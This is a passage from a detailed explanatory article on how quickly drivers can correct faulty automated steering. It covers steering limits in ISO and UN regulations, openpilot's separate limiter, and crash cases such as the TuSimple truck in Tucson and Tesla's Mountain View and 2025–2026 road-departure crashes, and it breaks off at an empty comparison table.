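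Russell and colleagues found that drivers needed no such period of adjustment when only the steering torque changed. A wheel that feels heavier or lighter after the automation switches off may therefore cause less trouble than a car that turns more sharply than expected. But the drivers experienced each change at the start of a run, whereas in a real fault the torque could change in the middle of a correction.

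The steering ratio of the Stanford car also changed much more than drivers would normally experience. The car became 7.5 times as sensitive, whereas in Vilela and Barbosa's first car, one degree of steering at the front wheels produces about 2.3 times as much sideways acceleration at 70 mph as at 30 mph. A driver who last steered on a slow road and has to correct a swerve on the highway faces a smaller change in sensitivity, but has no practice runs.

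### How long the car takes to settle

Drivers coming out of automation can steady a car about as well as other drivers if they have enough time. *Take-over performance in evasive manoeuvres* (Happee, Gold and colleagues, 2017) compared 243 manoeuvres around a blocked lane in a simulator at 120 km/h. After automated driving, people began to steer or brake 0.64 s later than manual drivers and then steered harder. The difference in steering was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for the late start.

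In most of these manoeuvres, drivers overshot the centre of the new lane by an average of no more than about 0.3 m, with or without prior automation. Prior automation therefore seems to make the steering harsher mainly by leaving drivers less time. But these drivers had 5 or 7 s before they would reach the obstacle, and the automation switched off when it asked them to take over. They did not have to steer against the automation or stop a swerve that had already begun.

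Drivers can take much longer to regain full control. Maggi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which drivers needed up to 15 s to stabilise the car's path after taking over. In their own experiment, drivers had to change lanes, sometimes with a car in the blind spot. They crashed half as often after 15 s of the transition as after 2 s. The simulator gave a poor view of the traffic alongside, so the crash rates may not apply to real cars. However, a driver who has just corrected a swerve may also not know what is in the next lane.

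The ADAS-TO recordings show danger increasing after a takeover on real roads. Of the 2,031 cases in which the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged, 78.5% had a lower minimum time to collision in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Among takeovers with braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 s after disengagement. Braking is only an analogy for steering. Both take time to change the car's motion, but a car can cross a 0.9 m lane margin in less than 1.2 s.

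In the ADAS-TO data, Wang and Zhou also found that braking usually came as a short burst around disengagement, while steering continued for several seconds. In 151 of the 3,820 takeovers with usable lane data (about 4%), the time to lane crossing, measured from the centre of the car, fell below 1 s in the five seconds after the takeover. The data do not show how many of these close approaches began with an automated steering error. Reviewers who watched 749 of the most safety-critical takeovers saw the car swaying abnormally from side to side in only 20.

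## Limits built into automated steering

Many drivers need a second or more to respond to a steering error, so engineers limit how quickly the automation can move the car. In *Safety*, comma.ai requires that openpilot not change the car's course faster than the driver can safely respond. It also requires that the driver be able to take back control at once by pressing the brake or the cancel button. comma.ai describes an alert driver as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

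A limit built into automated steering protects the driver only if it allows for realistic reaction times and still applies when the steering software is faulty.

### How sharply the standards let a car swerve

comma.ai bases its steering limits on ISO 11270, the lane keeping standard behind the 3 m/s² and 5 m/s³ used in the earlier examples. According to the text on iTeh Standards, systems must respect the acceleration limit, but the standard only recommends the jerk limit.

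The jerk limit applies to the average over half a second, so it allows sharper changes over shorter periods. An average of 5 m/s³ lets the lateral acceleration change by 2.5 m/s² in half a second. A system could jump from zero to 2.5 m/s² almost at once, hold it for half a second and then rise to 3 m/s² without exceeding the limit.

The table compares three ways of reaching 3 m/s². The last column assumes a 0.9 m lane margin and an instant correction of 3 m/s².

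| How the swerve builds up | Time to move 1 m | Time to reach the line | Latest response to stay in lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² at once | 0.82 s | 0.77 s | 0.55 s |
| 2.5 m/s² at once, the rest after half a second | 0.88 s | 0.84 s | 0.61 s |
| Steadily, at 5 m/s³ | 1.10 s | 1.05 s | 0.83 s |

With the stepped build-up, the car moves 1 m in 0.88 s. This is close to comma.ai's figure of 0.9 s, so comma.ai may have interpreted the jerk limit this way.

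The jerk limit matters more than the acceleration limit until the car reaches the line. With a steady jerk of 5 m/s³ and no limit on acceleration, the car would reach the line after 1.03 s, almost the same time as with both limits. The acceleration limit helps mainly afterwards, because it limits the sideways speed the driver has to remove.

Even the gentlest of the three swerves leaves many drivers too little time to stay in their lane. The drivers in the crosswind experiments were already steering and corrected most strongly after 0.75 to 0.90 s, so they might barely have kept the car in its lane. BMW's hands-free drivers took between 0.42 and 1.44 s to react, so the slower ones would have crossed the line. Even with an equally strong correction, a driver who responds after 1 s ends up about 0.6 m over the line, and one who responds after 1.5 s ends up about 3.5 m over it, almost the full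 width of the next lane.

ISO 11270 covers lane keeping assistance, which helps a driver who is steering. It states that these systems do not provide "automatic driving", which it defines as driving without, for example, a hand on the wheel. The standard's limits therefore don't show that a hands-free driver could recover. ISO has listed the 2014 standard for revision.

A stricter limit would give drivers more time, but the car also needs lateral acceleration to follow the road. For a driver who responds after 1.5 s to stay in the lane, the limit would have to be about 0.4 m/s², assuming the fault starts at full strength. At 70 mph, a car with that limit could not follow the gentle motorway bend in the earlier example, which has a radius of 2,000 m and requires 0.49 m/s². With a limit of 3 m/s², it can follow a bend with a radius of about 330 m.

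Engineers could instead limit only the acceleration beyond what the bend requires. That would allow a much tighter limit on a straight road, but the system would need data on the road's shape. If the limiter used the same camera as the steering software, one misread line could cause errors in both. A map could provide a second source, as long as it was up to date and the car's position estimate was accurate.

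### What the UN rules require

UNECE uses the same basic limits for Level 2 systems in Regulation 171:

| Situation | Limit |
|---|---|
| Keeping the lane, cars and vans | 3 m/s² |
| Keeping the lane, buses and trucks | 2.5 m/s² |
| Changing lanes | 1.5 m/s² beyond what the bend requires, and 3.5 m/s² in total |
| Lateral jerk | 5 m/s³, averaged over half a second |
| Force needed to override the steering | 50 N |

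Trucks have a lower acceleration limit than cars but still reach the lane line sooner, because they are wider and start closer to it. If the acceleration builds steadily at 5 m/s³, a truck with a 0.5 m lane margin reaches the line after about 0.87 s, compared with 1.05 s for the car.

Cars and vans may exceed 3 m/s² while keeping their lane, for example to avoid disturbing other traffic. The system must show the driver what is happening, stay controllable and travel no faster than the speed limit it has detected. It may not exceed 3 m/s² while warning the driver to pay attention.

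These numbers apply to a working system. Regulation 171 sets no maximum swerve for failures and requires only in general terms that they stay controllable. Possible ways to keep them controllable include limiting the steering output, adjusting the car's position in the lane and monitoring the driver. UNECE uses the phrase "shall be designed to" for requirements that are easier to verify by examining a design than by testing performance. The approval authority therefore has to judge whether the manufacturer's limits are strict enough.

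When a Level 2 system detects a failure that affects safety, it must reduce its assistance gradually if that is safe and show at least a warning light. Neither measure helps if the system does not detect the failure. Manufacturers must also list any operating limits that the system cannot detect and explain to the authority why it is safe for the system not to detect them.

UN Regulation 79 covers steering equipment more generally, including systems that briefly correct the steering. Under its 03 series of amendments, these systems must also let the driver override them with no more than 50 N of force. If the power assistance fails, the steering angle must not change immediately. The regulation assumes only one failure of the steering equipment at a time unless it specifies otherwise, but an automated system may command a swerve when none of that equipment has failed.

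The 50 N limit lets a driver overpower the automation, but the driver may still not have enough time to do so. The limit is more than five times the force needed to hold the wheel against the 1.7 Nm torque in the Jeep experiment.

### Hands-free rules in 2026

The original Regulation 171 allows only short periods without a hand on the wheel. Above 10 km/h, the car must prompt the driver to hold the wheel after 5 s, or after up to 10 s if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. UNECE reserved a place in the text for hands-free rules and has been working on amendments since.

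In January 2026, UNECE's working party on automated vehicles adopted a draft second series of amendments to UN R171 and sent it for a vote in June. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, the draft covers manoeuvres that the system starts by itself away from highways, or while it is not prompting the driver to hold the wheel. The entry also lists a proposal to let cars withhold these prompts at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads.

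Some governments have questioned the changes. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The head of the drafting group replied that each new series added uses and was not meant to fix safety deficiencies. Norway's representative welcomed better driver monitoring but warned that the hands-free extensions could bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

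A driver whose hands are off the wheel loses some of the time that steering limits provide. Reaching for the wheel takes about 0.3 s, more than a third of the 0.83 s available in the gentlest of the three swerves.

EU governments are due to vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to approve Tesla Assisted Driving, the Level 2 system formerly called Full Self-Driving. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have already approved it. A rejection would invalidate those approvals. France, which had raised concerns about speed and driver monitoring, now plans to vote in favour after Tesla made changes to both.

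The public cannot see how the first approval dealt with steering faults. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that the Dutch regulator approved Tesla's system under Regulation 171 in April but sealed its safety review at the company's request. The regulation also sets no numerical limit for faults, so outsiders can't tell how severe a swerve the regulator considered controllable.

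The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objects to the wider approval. Its *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) warns that the approval could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads. On many rural roads, a car that swerves over the centre line moves into oncoming traffic.

### How controllability sets the reliability of the parts

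ISO 26262 combines the controllability grade (C0 to C3) with ratings for severity (S0 to S3) and exposure to the driving situation (E0 to E4). The standard uses a table to find the safety level, but when all three ratings are at least 1, adding their numbers gives the same result: 7 leads to level A, 8 to B, 9 to C and 10 to D. Level D therefore requires the highest rating in all three categories. If the sum is below 7, the manufacturer's normal quality management is enough.

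In their US government study of lane centering, Becker and colleagues gave excessive steering a D at every automation level. They did so even for a Level 2 driver who is paying attention, which means they rated the fault C3 in at least one common situation. They set the following safety goals, each with its own level:

| Safety goal | Attentive Level 2 driver | Inattentive Level 2 driver |
|---|---|---|
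| Prevent excessive steering that takes the car out of its lane | D | D |
| Prevent insufficient steering that takes the car out of its lane | B | D |
| Prevent unexpected loss of lane centering | B | D |
| Ensure a proper handover between the driver and the system | B | D |
| Coordinate steering with other vehicle systems | B | D |

The difference between the first two goals fits the earlier calculations, in which the driver had more time when the steering was lost on a gentle motorway bend than when the car swerved.

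Becker and colleagues treat inattention as foreseeable misuse. They cite a study in which distracted drivers took about 0.7 s to steer after a warning they could hear or feel, and their cars crossed the lane line by up to about 1 m. Other studies they cite suggest that drivers may need around 10 s to refocus on the road.

A manufacturer can still offer lane centering if a steering fault is rated uncontrollable, but it has to make the fault extremely unlikely or stop it before it causes harm. For level D, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours of operation. A million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, could have up to four such failures annually and still meet the target. Software errors are not random in this way, so the standard relies on stricter design, review and testing to prevent them.

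The D rating for excessive steering also assumes that nothing limits the automation's torque. A dependable limiter could make the same software error controllable for the driver. ISO 26262 allows engineers to divide a strict requirement between parts if they can show the parts fail independently. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep the limiter separate from the complex software that chooses the car's path.

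### Barriers between the software and the wheels

openpilot has a separate limiter of this kind. Its driving software sends commands to the car through the panda, a small device with its own processor. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* explains that the panda allows commands only after the driver has switched on cruise control, and pressing the brake must cancel that permission immediately. It also restricts the commands themselves. comma.ai added these restrictions after testing how cars responded to injected commands.

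None of these functions depends on openpilot's neural network, so a developer can change the network without changing the limiter. comma.ai also relies on the car's own electronics to limit what driver-assistance commands can do. The company bars modified versions of openpilot from its servers if they weaken the checks on excessive steering.

A torque cap keeps the automated steering weak enough for the driver to overpower, and a rate cap gives a driver holding the wheel time to feel the torque build up. Neither cap directly limits how far the car moves, because the same torque can have different effects at different speeds. The manufacturer has to measure how each car responds and set the caps accordingly.

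The limiter must also handle commands that exceed its caps. If it reduces them to the maximum allowed, a persistent fault becomes a continuous swerve at that maximum. Becker and colleagues instead recommend alerting the driver and moving to a safe state, which may mean switching off lane centering. comma.ai argues that a Level 2 system can always safely do nothing, but this requires the driver to be ready to steer. On the 500 m rural bend in the earlier example, a car that stops steering crosses the edge of its lane after about 1.1 s.

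#### Rejecting old commands

An out-of-date command can be dangerous even when it is within every limit, as in the TuSimple crash. Suppose the steering receives an old command to follow that 500 m bend when the car is already on a straight road. The resulting sideways acceleration of 1.4 m/s² is less than half the usual limit, but it would take the car over the lane line in about 1.1 s.

A checksum, a number used to detect whether data changed in transit, cannot catch an old command that arrives intact. The software can attach a time or a counter to each command so that the steering controller can reject commands that are too old or repeated. If new commands stop arriving, the controller also needs to end its assistance safely, because holding the last steering angle could cause the same swerve.

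Becker and colleagues set separate time limits for calculating a steering correction and for carrying it out. They don't specify the limits in seconds because these depend on the design.

#### Checking whether a command is plausible

A plausibility check compares a steering command with other information about the car, such as its speed and rate of rotation. Becker and colleagues describe how electrical interference could corrupt the speed signal and make the system calculate the wrong amount of steering. In Vilela and Barbosa's first car, a wheel angle suitable for 30 mph would produce about 2.3 times as much lateral acceleration at 70 mph. Comparing the speed signal with a separate measurement could catch the error before the wheels turn.

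These checks need some tolerance because sensors never agree perfectly, and a very sensitive check could switch off the steering when nothing is wrong. Becker and colleagues therefore require systems to limit false alarms as well as detect faults. A looser check causes fewer unnecessary shutdowns but lets larger errors reach the steering.

#### Redundant steering

If the outputs of two controllers disagree, the system can detect that one is faulty but may not be able to identify which. It then has to move to a safe state. With three controllers, the system can follow the two that agree and keep steering.

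Backup controllers are of little use if a single failure can still disable the sensors, power supply or steering motor. Becker and colleagues suggest that braking the wheels on one side could turn the car if the steering motor fails. They say a system that shuts down and leaves no other way to turn the car is generally suitable only when an attentive driver is ready to take over.

Some automated cars will have no driver who can correct the steering. In March 2026, the UN vehicle rules forum adopted changes that allow approval of automated vehicles without manual controls, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025). Override force does not apply to a car with no steering wheel, which must handle every steering fault itself.

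Redundant controllers protect poorly against errors they share. Three computers running the same software on the same camera image may all choose the same wrong path, so a vote among them would not catch the error. Using different sensors, such as a camera and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), reduces this risk, but their results are harder to compare because they produce different kinds of data.

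### What steering limits cannot prevent

A limiter checks how sharply the car turns, but it may not be able to check whether the car should be turning at all. If the software mistakes an exit lane for the main road, it can steer smoothly in the wrong direction. Even at a lateral acceleration of 1 m/s², a third of the usual limit, the driver has to respond within 0.95 s to stay in the lane. The limiter may not detect the error, because following an ordinary bend can require the same acceleration.

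To stop this kind of error, an independent check would have to compare the planned path with the road. That is much harder than checking steering torque or angle, because the check needs its own reliable view of the lane.

Systems that drive in towns create another difficulty, because turning at a junction requires much larger wheel angles than following a highway. A fixed cap that allowed those turns would be far too loose at 70 mph. The cap therefore has to tighten as the car speeds up. Rearranging the earlier formula for lateral acceleration gives the largest wheel angle, δ, that keeps the acceleration at or below a:

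δ = a(L/v² + K)

For Vilela and Barbosa's first car, with a limit of 3 m/s² and a 2.8 m wheelbase, the result is:

| Speed | Largest angle of the front wheels |
|---|---|
| 10 mph | 25° |
| 30 mph | 3.9° |
| 50 mph | 2.1° |
| 70 mph | 1.7° |

A cap that changes with speed is only as reliable as its speed measurement. If the limiter received a reading of 30 mph when the car was travelling at 70 mph, it would allow 3.9 degrees of steering. That would produce nearly 7 m/s² of lateral acceleration, close to the limit of the tyres' grip on a typical dry road. The limiter therefore needs to check the speed independently and use the tighter cap if the measurements differ.

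Emergency steering also needs to act quickly, since a swerve that is too gentle may not avoid the obstacle. UN Regulation 79 allows such a system to act only when it detects a risk of collision, and requires it to warn the driver no later than when it starts to steer. The system generally must not take the car across lane markings. On a side with no marking, it may move the car sideways by no more than 0.75 m.

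This limit on distance would restrict a swerve caused by a false alarm better than a limit on acceleration alone. A car that swerved 0.75 m from the centre of a normal highway lane to avoid something that wasn't there would still be 0.15 m from the line. But if the system also had the lane's position wrong, the car could cross the real line while the system calculated that it had stayed inside.

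## Crashes in which the automation appears to have steered wrongly

Automated steering has sent vehicles into roadside barriers at highway speed, and in one fatal crash the car recorded the error almost second by second. Crash records can't show how often drivers correct such errors, because there is usually no public record when a driver steers back in time.

### What crash records leave out

In the United States, a 2021 NHTSA order requires manufacturers to report a crash if a Level 2 driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of impact and either someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle needed towing. This summary of the rule comes from *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, by the electric-car news site Electrek. Manufacturers do not have to report a car that swerves over the line and returns without hitting anything.

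Without a count of corrected errors, nobody can calculate how often drivers succeed. Ten crashes in a database could come from 20 steering errors, of which drivers corrected half, or from 1,000, of which they corrected 99%.

The 30-second rule also includes crashes that may have nothing to do with automated steering. At 70 mph, a car travels about 940 m in 30 seconds, so the driver may have switched the system off and steered for most of that distance before the crash.

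Comparing manufacturers is difficult too. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the reports, with nearly 4,000 crashes, but Electrek believes that Tesla's cars cover more miles with driver assistance than any other company's. NHTSA has cautioned that Tesla's count may look high because its cars send crash data to the company automatically, according to Fortune's *Tesla cars involved in 10 of the 11 new crash deaths* (2022). Other manufacturers may learn of a crash late or never.

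### The TuSimple truck in Tucson

On 6 April 2022, a semi-trailer truck with TuSimple's automated driving system was travelling at 65 mph (105 km/h) on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona. When the safety driver and test engineer aboard tried to switch on the automation, the truck abruptly veered left, cut across the highway and hit a concrete barrier.

The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022) describes an internal company report on the cause of the crash. According to the report, someone in the cab had not properly rebooted the system before engaging it, and the truck carried out a two-and-a-half-minute-old left-turn command that the system should have erased. At a steady 65 mph, the truck would have travelled about 4.4 km in that time, so the command had no connection with the road ahead.

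The safety driver took hold of the steering, but the left front tyre and the panel beside it still touched the barrier. TuSimple's report to NHTSA, quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022), lists a scuffed tyre and a damaged radar unit. Nobody was hurt. The Wall Street Journal wrote that the truck "slammed into" the barrier, while TuSimple told NHTSA that the driver had prevented a crash. The light damage suggests a glancing contact, so the driver had probably removed much of the truck's sideways speed before it touched the barrier.

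Neither account gives the truck's starting lane, its sideways acceleration or the driver's reaction time. If, for example, the truck had 3.5 m between its side and the barrier and accelerated sideways at 3 m/s², it would reach the barrier in about 1.5 s. A driver who limited the correction to 1.5 m/s² to avoid tipping the trailer would have to respond within 0.9 s to stop short of the barrier. With another lane between the truck and the barrier, the driver would have longer but might hit a vehicle in that lane.

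The driver in Tucson was also better prepared than most. The driver had training and a colleague watching the system, and had just tried to engage it, which is when a test driver has most reason to expect trouble. An ordinary driver facing the same swerve after an hour of uneventful automated driving would have none of these advantages.

#### The dispute over blame

TuSimple called the event "a failed attempt to engage the system as a result of human error". Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, among them Koopman, told The Wall Street Journal that blaming it all on human error was misleading because the automation had turned the wheel. They argued that ordinary safeguards would have prevented the crash in three ways:

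- The system should not have let anyone engage it when it was not working properly.
- The truck should not have acted on a command even a couple of hundredths of a second old. In 0.02 s, it travels only about 0.6 m.
- The system should never have allowed so sharp a turn at 65 mph.

The researchers' argument is stronger, because the crew's mistake explains why the system was in the wrong state but not why a truck at highway speed carried out an old command to turn left. Checks on a command's age are meant to prevent this. TuSimple's own remedy was partly technical. It changed the system so that nobody could engage it until the computer was fully functional, which a former TuSimple engineer said was long overdue.

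According to people familiar with the matter, safety drivers had also complained that turning the steering wheel did not always switch off the automation, and managers had dismissed the complaints. TuSimple replied that it sought and reviewed employees' concerns. The Wall Street Journal does not link this problem to the Tucson crash.

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses, opened a safety investigation, and NHTSA joined it. According to The Truckers Report, a trucking website, TuSimple later said that the FMCSA had cleared it and imposed no penalties. Even if it did, that would not mean that a driver could have controlled the swerve.

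TuSimple also said this was the first road incident it had been responsible for in seven years and 7.2 million miles of testing. That count excludes any steering errors that its safety drivers corrected before they caused an incident.

### The Tesla crash in Mountain View

A driver in Mountain View, California, had several seconds to avoid a barrier but did nothing. On the morning of 23 March 2018, the driver's Tesla Model X was heading south on US Highway 101 in the second lane from the left, with Autopilot controlling its speed and steering. An exit lane split off to the car's left, leaving a paved triangle, called a gore area, between the two roads.

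The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* describes the car moving left into the gore, the area between diverging lanes, and hitting a crash attenuator, a cushion at the end of a concrete barrier, at about 71 mph. An earlier crash had damaged the attenuator and nobody had repaired it. The driver died. In *Tesla crash*, Wagman (2020) reconstructs the last ten seconds from the car data that the NTSB analysed.

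| Time before impact | Distance to the attenuator | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 s | Over 171 m | The Tesla followed another vehicle, about 25 m behind it. |
| 5.9 s | 171 m | Autopilot steered left towards the gore. The car detected no effort by the driver on the wheel. |
| About 5 s | Not given | The system lost the lane lines and began following lines into the gore. |
| 3.9 s | 114 m | It no longer detected a vehicle ahead and accelerated from 62 mph towards its set speed of 75 mph. |
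| About 3.5 s | Not given | The car was nearly centred in the gore, tracking the painted lines on both sides. |
| 0 s | 0 m | It hit the attenuator at about 71 mph. |

The driver neither braked nor steered. The failure was silent, since the car's collision warning did not sound and its automatic emergency braking did not activate.

Tesla said soon afterwards that the driver had received several visual warnings and one audible warning to hold the wheel, according to SBS's *Tesla confirms 'Autopilot' was engaged during fatal crash*. But ISHN's *Driver mystery behind Tesla crash*, citing the NTSB's preliminary findings, reports that the car gave these warnings more than 15 minutes before the crash. The car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds, but not in the final six.

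The NTSB found that Autopilot steered into the gore because of the system's limitations. It found that the driver did not respond because they were distracted, probably by a phone game, and relied too much on the system. It also blamed the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver. NTSB staff could not establish exactly why the car turned, but they thought that faded lane lines, bright sunshine and the vehicle ahead had probably combined to cause the error.

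#### The same error a month earlier

The driver had corrected this error before. His family told investigators that the car often steered towards the gore at that spot and that he had to take over. Investigators then checked 15 days of the car's earlier data and found another case, described in *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?* (Wagman, 2020). On 27 February 2018, with the driver's hands on the wheel, Autopilot turned the steering wheel 6 degrees towards the gore. Two seconds later, the wheel moved to 1.3 degrees the other way, and the car did not crash.

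This is a rare record of a successful correction on a public road, and investigators found it only because the driver later died. The correction and the fatal crash are close to a natural experiment because they involved the same car, driver and place. The main difference was probably the driver's attention. He had also learned where to expect the error, so his correction does not show how quickly a driver would respond when first encountering it.

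The turn was fairly gentle. In Vilela and Barbosa's first car, 6 degrees at the steering wheel would produce about 0.7 m/s² of sideways acceleration at 70 mph on a straight road, similar to the drifts in BMW's road test. With a lane margin of 0.9 m, a driver would have to respond within about 1.2 s to stay in the lane. These figures are only a rough guide because the Tesla is a different car and its speed in February is unknown.

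### Room to recover after leaving the lane

In the fatal crash, the Tesla was nearly in the middle of the gore only 2.4 s after it first turned left. A driver who took 1.5 s to react might have put a wheel or two over the line, but the gore was empty paved road and the attenuator was still far ahead.

Braking alone could have saved the driver, even if they had noticed nothing for the first two seconds of the steering error. Suppose the driver looked up when the car began to accelerate, 3.9 s before impact, and took 1.5 s to press the brake. The car would then have been about 72 m from the attenuator, travelling at 29 m/s. Braking at 6 m/s², it would have stopped in about 71 m, just short of the attenuator.

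In the earlier example, the TuSimple truck would have hit the barrier in less than two seconds if the driver had not responded. Even an attentive driver may respond too late when a vehicle swerves sharply next to a barrier. In the Mountain View crash, a driver would have had more than enough time to respond, but only if they were watching the road.

The Mountain View driver's inaction was not unusual. NHTSA analysed 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla on Autopilot hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path. Thirteen of these crashes killed a total of 14 people. NHTSA found that crashes were often severe when the driver was not paying attention and the system met something it could not handle, because neither reacted properly. These crashes did not necessarily involve steering errors, but they show that having a long time to react does not help a driver who is looking elsewhere.

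According to Wagman, one Tesla software update after the Mountain View crash gave a visual alert after 60 s without detected hands at 25 mph and after 10 s at 90 mph. Even the 10-second limit would have been too long to trigger an alert before the Mountain View crash, because the car had gone only about 6 s without detecting the driver's hands at impact. But the same update also alerted drivers sooner when the car found no valid lane line or an unusual one, which would suit this failure much better.

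Another change made the car brake at full force when it reached the end of the space it classified as drivable, with up to 2.5 s of warning. In Mountain View, a driver who took a second to respond to such a warning would have braked too late to stop. Automatic braking would start sooner, but Tesla intended it mainly to warn the driver and soften the impact, not to prevent every crash at highway speed.

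### Road departures with Tesla's systems on in 2025 and 2026

More recent Tesla crashes are much harder to reconstruct. Electrek has been matching Tesla's reports on Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD) to fatal crashes in the news. By 15 October 2026 it had listed nine. In four, the car left the road; the others involved cars stopped in traffic or collisions at intersections. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three further cases.

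Electrek can identify a crash by comparing the place, month, vehicle and time in Tesla's report with police and press accounts, then checking that no other fatal Tesla crash fits. But most of the information about how the car behaved is missing. Tesla has redacted the description of events in 99.9% of its reports, calling it confidential business information. Electrek found that GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs.

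**Pattonsburg, Missouri.** On the afternoon of 14 April 2025, a 2024 Model Y was heading south on Interstate 35 when it ran off the west side of the road and hit a guardrail, killing the driver. Police reported only that it had gone off the road. Tesla logged a speed of 73 mph in a 70 mph zone, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*. The report predates the "Verified Engaged" label that Tesla now uses when its data confirm that the system was on.

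**Vinemont, Alabama.** On the evening of 7 December 2025, a 2021 Model Y left Highway 157, hit two trees and caught fire. The driver died, and a passer-by rescued her baby. Electrek's *Data confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in crash that killed a mother* reports that Tesla marked the system "Verified Engaged" and the speed as 55 mph. Tesla marked the road type and the object hit as "unknown", although police had reported both.

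On 22 August 2026, a 2021 Tesla Model Y heading south on Route 55 in Vineland, New Jersey, ran off the left side of the road, crossed the grass median and hit a tree. The car then slid into the opposite lanes and hit an SUV, killing the SUV's driver. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control, and *1 dead, 2 others injured following crash on Route 55* (6abc, 2026) did not mention automation. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had marked the system "Verified Engaged".

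| Crash | What Tesla disclosed | What it redacted or marked unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Pattonsburg | System on, 73 mph, hit a fixed object, one death, crash data available | Redacted: description of events, whether the road was within the system's operating area, and system, hardware and software versions |
| Vinemont | "Verified Engaged", 55 mph, one death, crash data available | Redacted: description of events, operating area and software version. Unknown: type of road and object hit |
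| Vineland | "Verified Engaged", one death | Parts of the report. Tesla redacts the description, software version and operating area in virtually all its reports |

The redactions hide whether these cars swerved or drifted. Suppose a car is centered in its lane, 0.9 m from the line, with a guardrail 3 m beyond the line. A steady drift of 0.3 m/s would take 13 s to reach the guardrail, long enough for almost any attentive driver to respond. A swerve with a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² would take 1.6 s. A public report that gives only the car's speed and what it hit would look the same in both cases.

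Electrek found that leaving the lane or road is the most common movement in the Tesla crash reports that disclose what the car did before the crash, and describes this as a pattern in the systems' failures. The finding is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show why the cars left the road. Drivers steering for themselves also run off the road, and many of these reports may include a driver's last-moment action.

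### What "engaged" can mean

An automated system being on during a crash does not prove that it steered wrongly. On 19 June 2026 in Katy, Texas, for example, a Tesla Model 3 with FSD on went straight through an intersection where it had to turn right, left the road and hit a house, killing someone inside. The car's data indicated that the driver had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The car was going more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

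In Clute, Texas, another Model 3 left the road and hit a pool in a park, and its driver died. Electrek found that Tesla had marked the system "Verified Engaged" and logged a speed of 104 mph on a street. Police thought the driver might have had a medical emergency. Tesla redacted the account of the crash, so the public cannot tell whether the driver was pressing the accelerator.

Several other sequences could produce the same "engaged" label after a road departure. The automation might swerve, or reach a limit in a bend and stop steering. The driver might knock the wheel and switch the automated steering off without noticing, or swerve to avoid something and lose control. The driver might also correct a small error too hard, as in the overcorrection crashes in Florida. Overcorrection could also begin with an error by the automation.

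The reported speeds, 73 mph in Pattonsburg and 55 mph in Vinemont, may also differ from the speeds at which those cars left the road. Electrek's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* describes a crash in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, for which Tesla logged a pre-crash speed of only 4 mph. The impact killed the other driver and set off the Tesla's airbags, so Electrek concludes that the logged speed was probably a snapshot from before the crash.

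VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11718949*, from January 2026, describes something closer to a sudden swerve. The owner of a 2025 Model Y says that FSD switched off without warning on a highway about 1 second before the car steered into a concrete divider. Two people were injured. If the account is accurate, the driver had about as long to react as BMW's hands-free drivers took to react to a mild drift.

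But the complaint gives only one side, and a driver in a crash can't easily judge the order of events within a second. The driver may have turned the wheel or braked first, as drivers usually did in the takeovers that Wang and Zhou studied. Data from the car could show whether FSD disengaged before the driver acted or because of what the driver did.

### Crash data and open investigations

Investigators need the steering angle, the force the driver applied to the wheel and the automation's commands, all timed by the same clock, to tell a swerve by the automation from a driver's mistake. The Mountain View crash is unusual because much of this data became public. In the Pattonsburg and Vinemont crashes, Tesla told NHTSA that it held data from the event data recorder, which records the moments around a crash, but Tesla has not published it. Electrek has asked the police for the data and asked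 whether they received the raw records or only Tesla's interpretation.

In 2026, the NTSB recommended that regulators require every new car capable of Level 2 driving to record whether the system was available, when it engaged or would not activate, what alerts it gave, and whether lane centering or other functions had faults. These records would help investigators identify faults that the system detected. To investigate a swerve that the system commanded, they would also need the planned path or the camera images.

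Several US investigations touch on these questions:

- NHTSA (2025) told Tesla in December 2025 that it was examining whether FSD responds properly to lane markings, traffic signals and signs.
- NHTSA opened a more advanced investigation, called an engineering analysis, in March 2026. It covers about 3.2 million Teslas, according to The Crash Report, a vehicle-safety site.
- NHTSA is also investigating how Tesla reports its crashes, as Electrek notes.
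- Both the NTSB and NHTSA are investigating the crash in Katy.

The Office of Senator Markey (2026) argued in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA that Tesla's safety statistics for FSD were misleading and exposed dangerous gaps in the information NHTSA collects. None of these inquiries has publicly established that a steering error caused the crashes in Pattonsburg, Vinemont or Vineland.

### The cases compared

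In the table, "unknown" means that neither Tesla nor the authorities have made the information public in the accounts above.

| Case | Speed | Kind of error | Time available | Driver's action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
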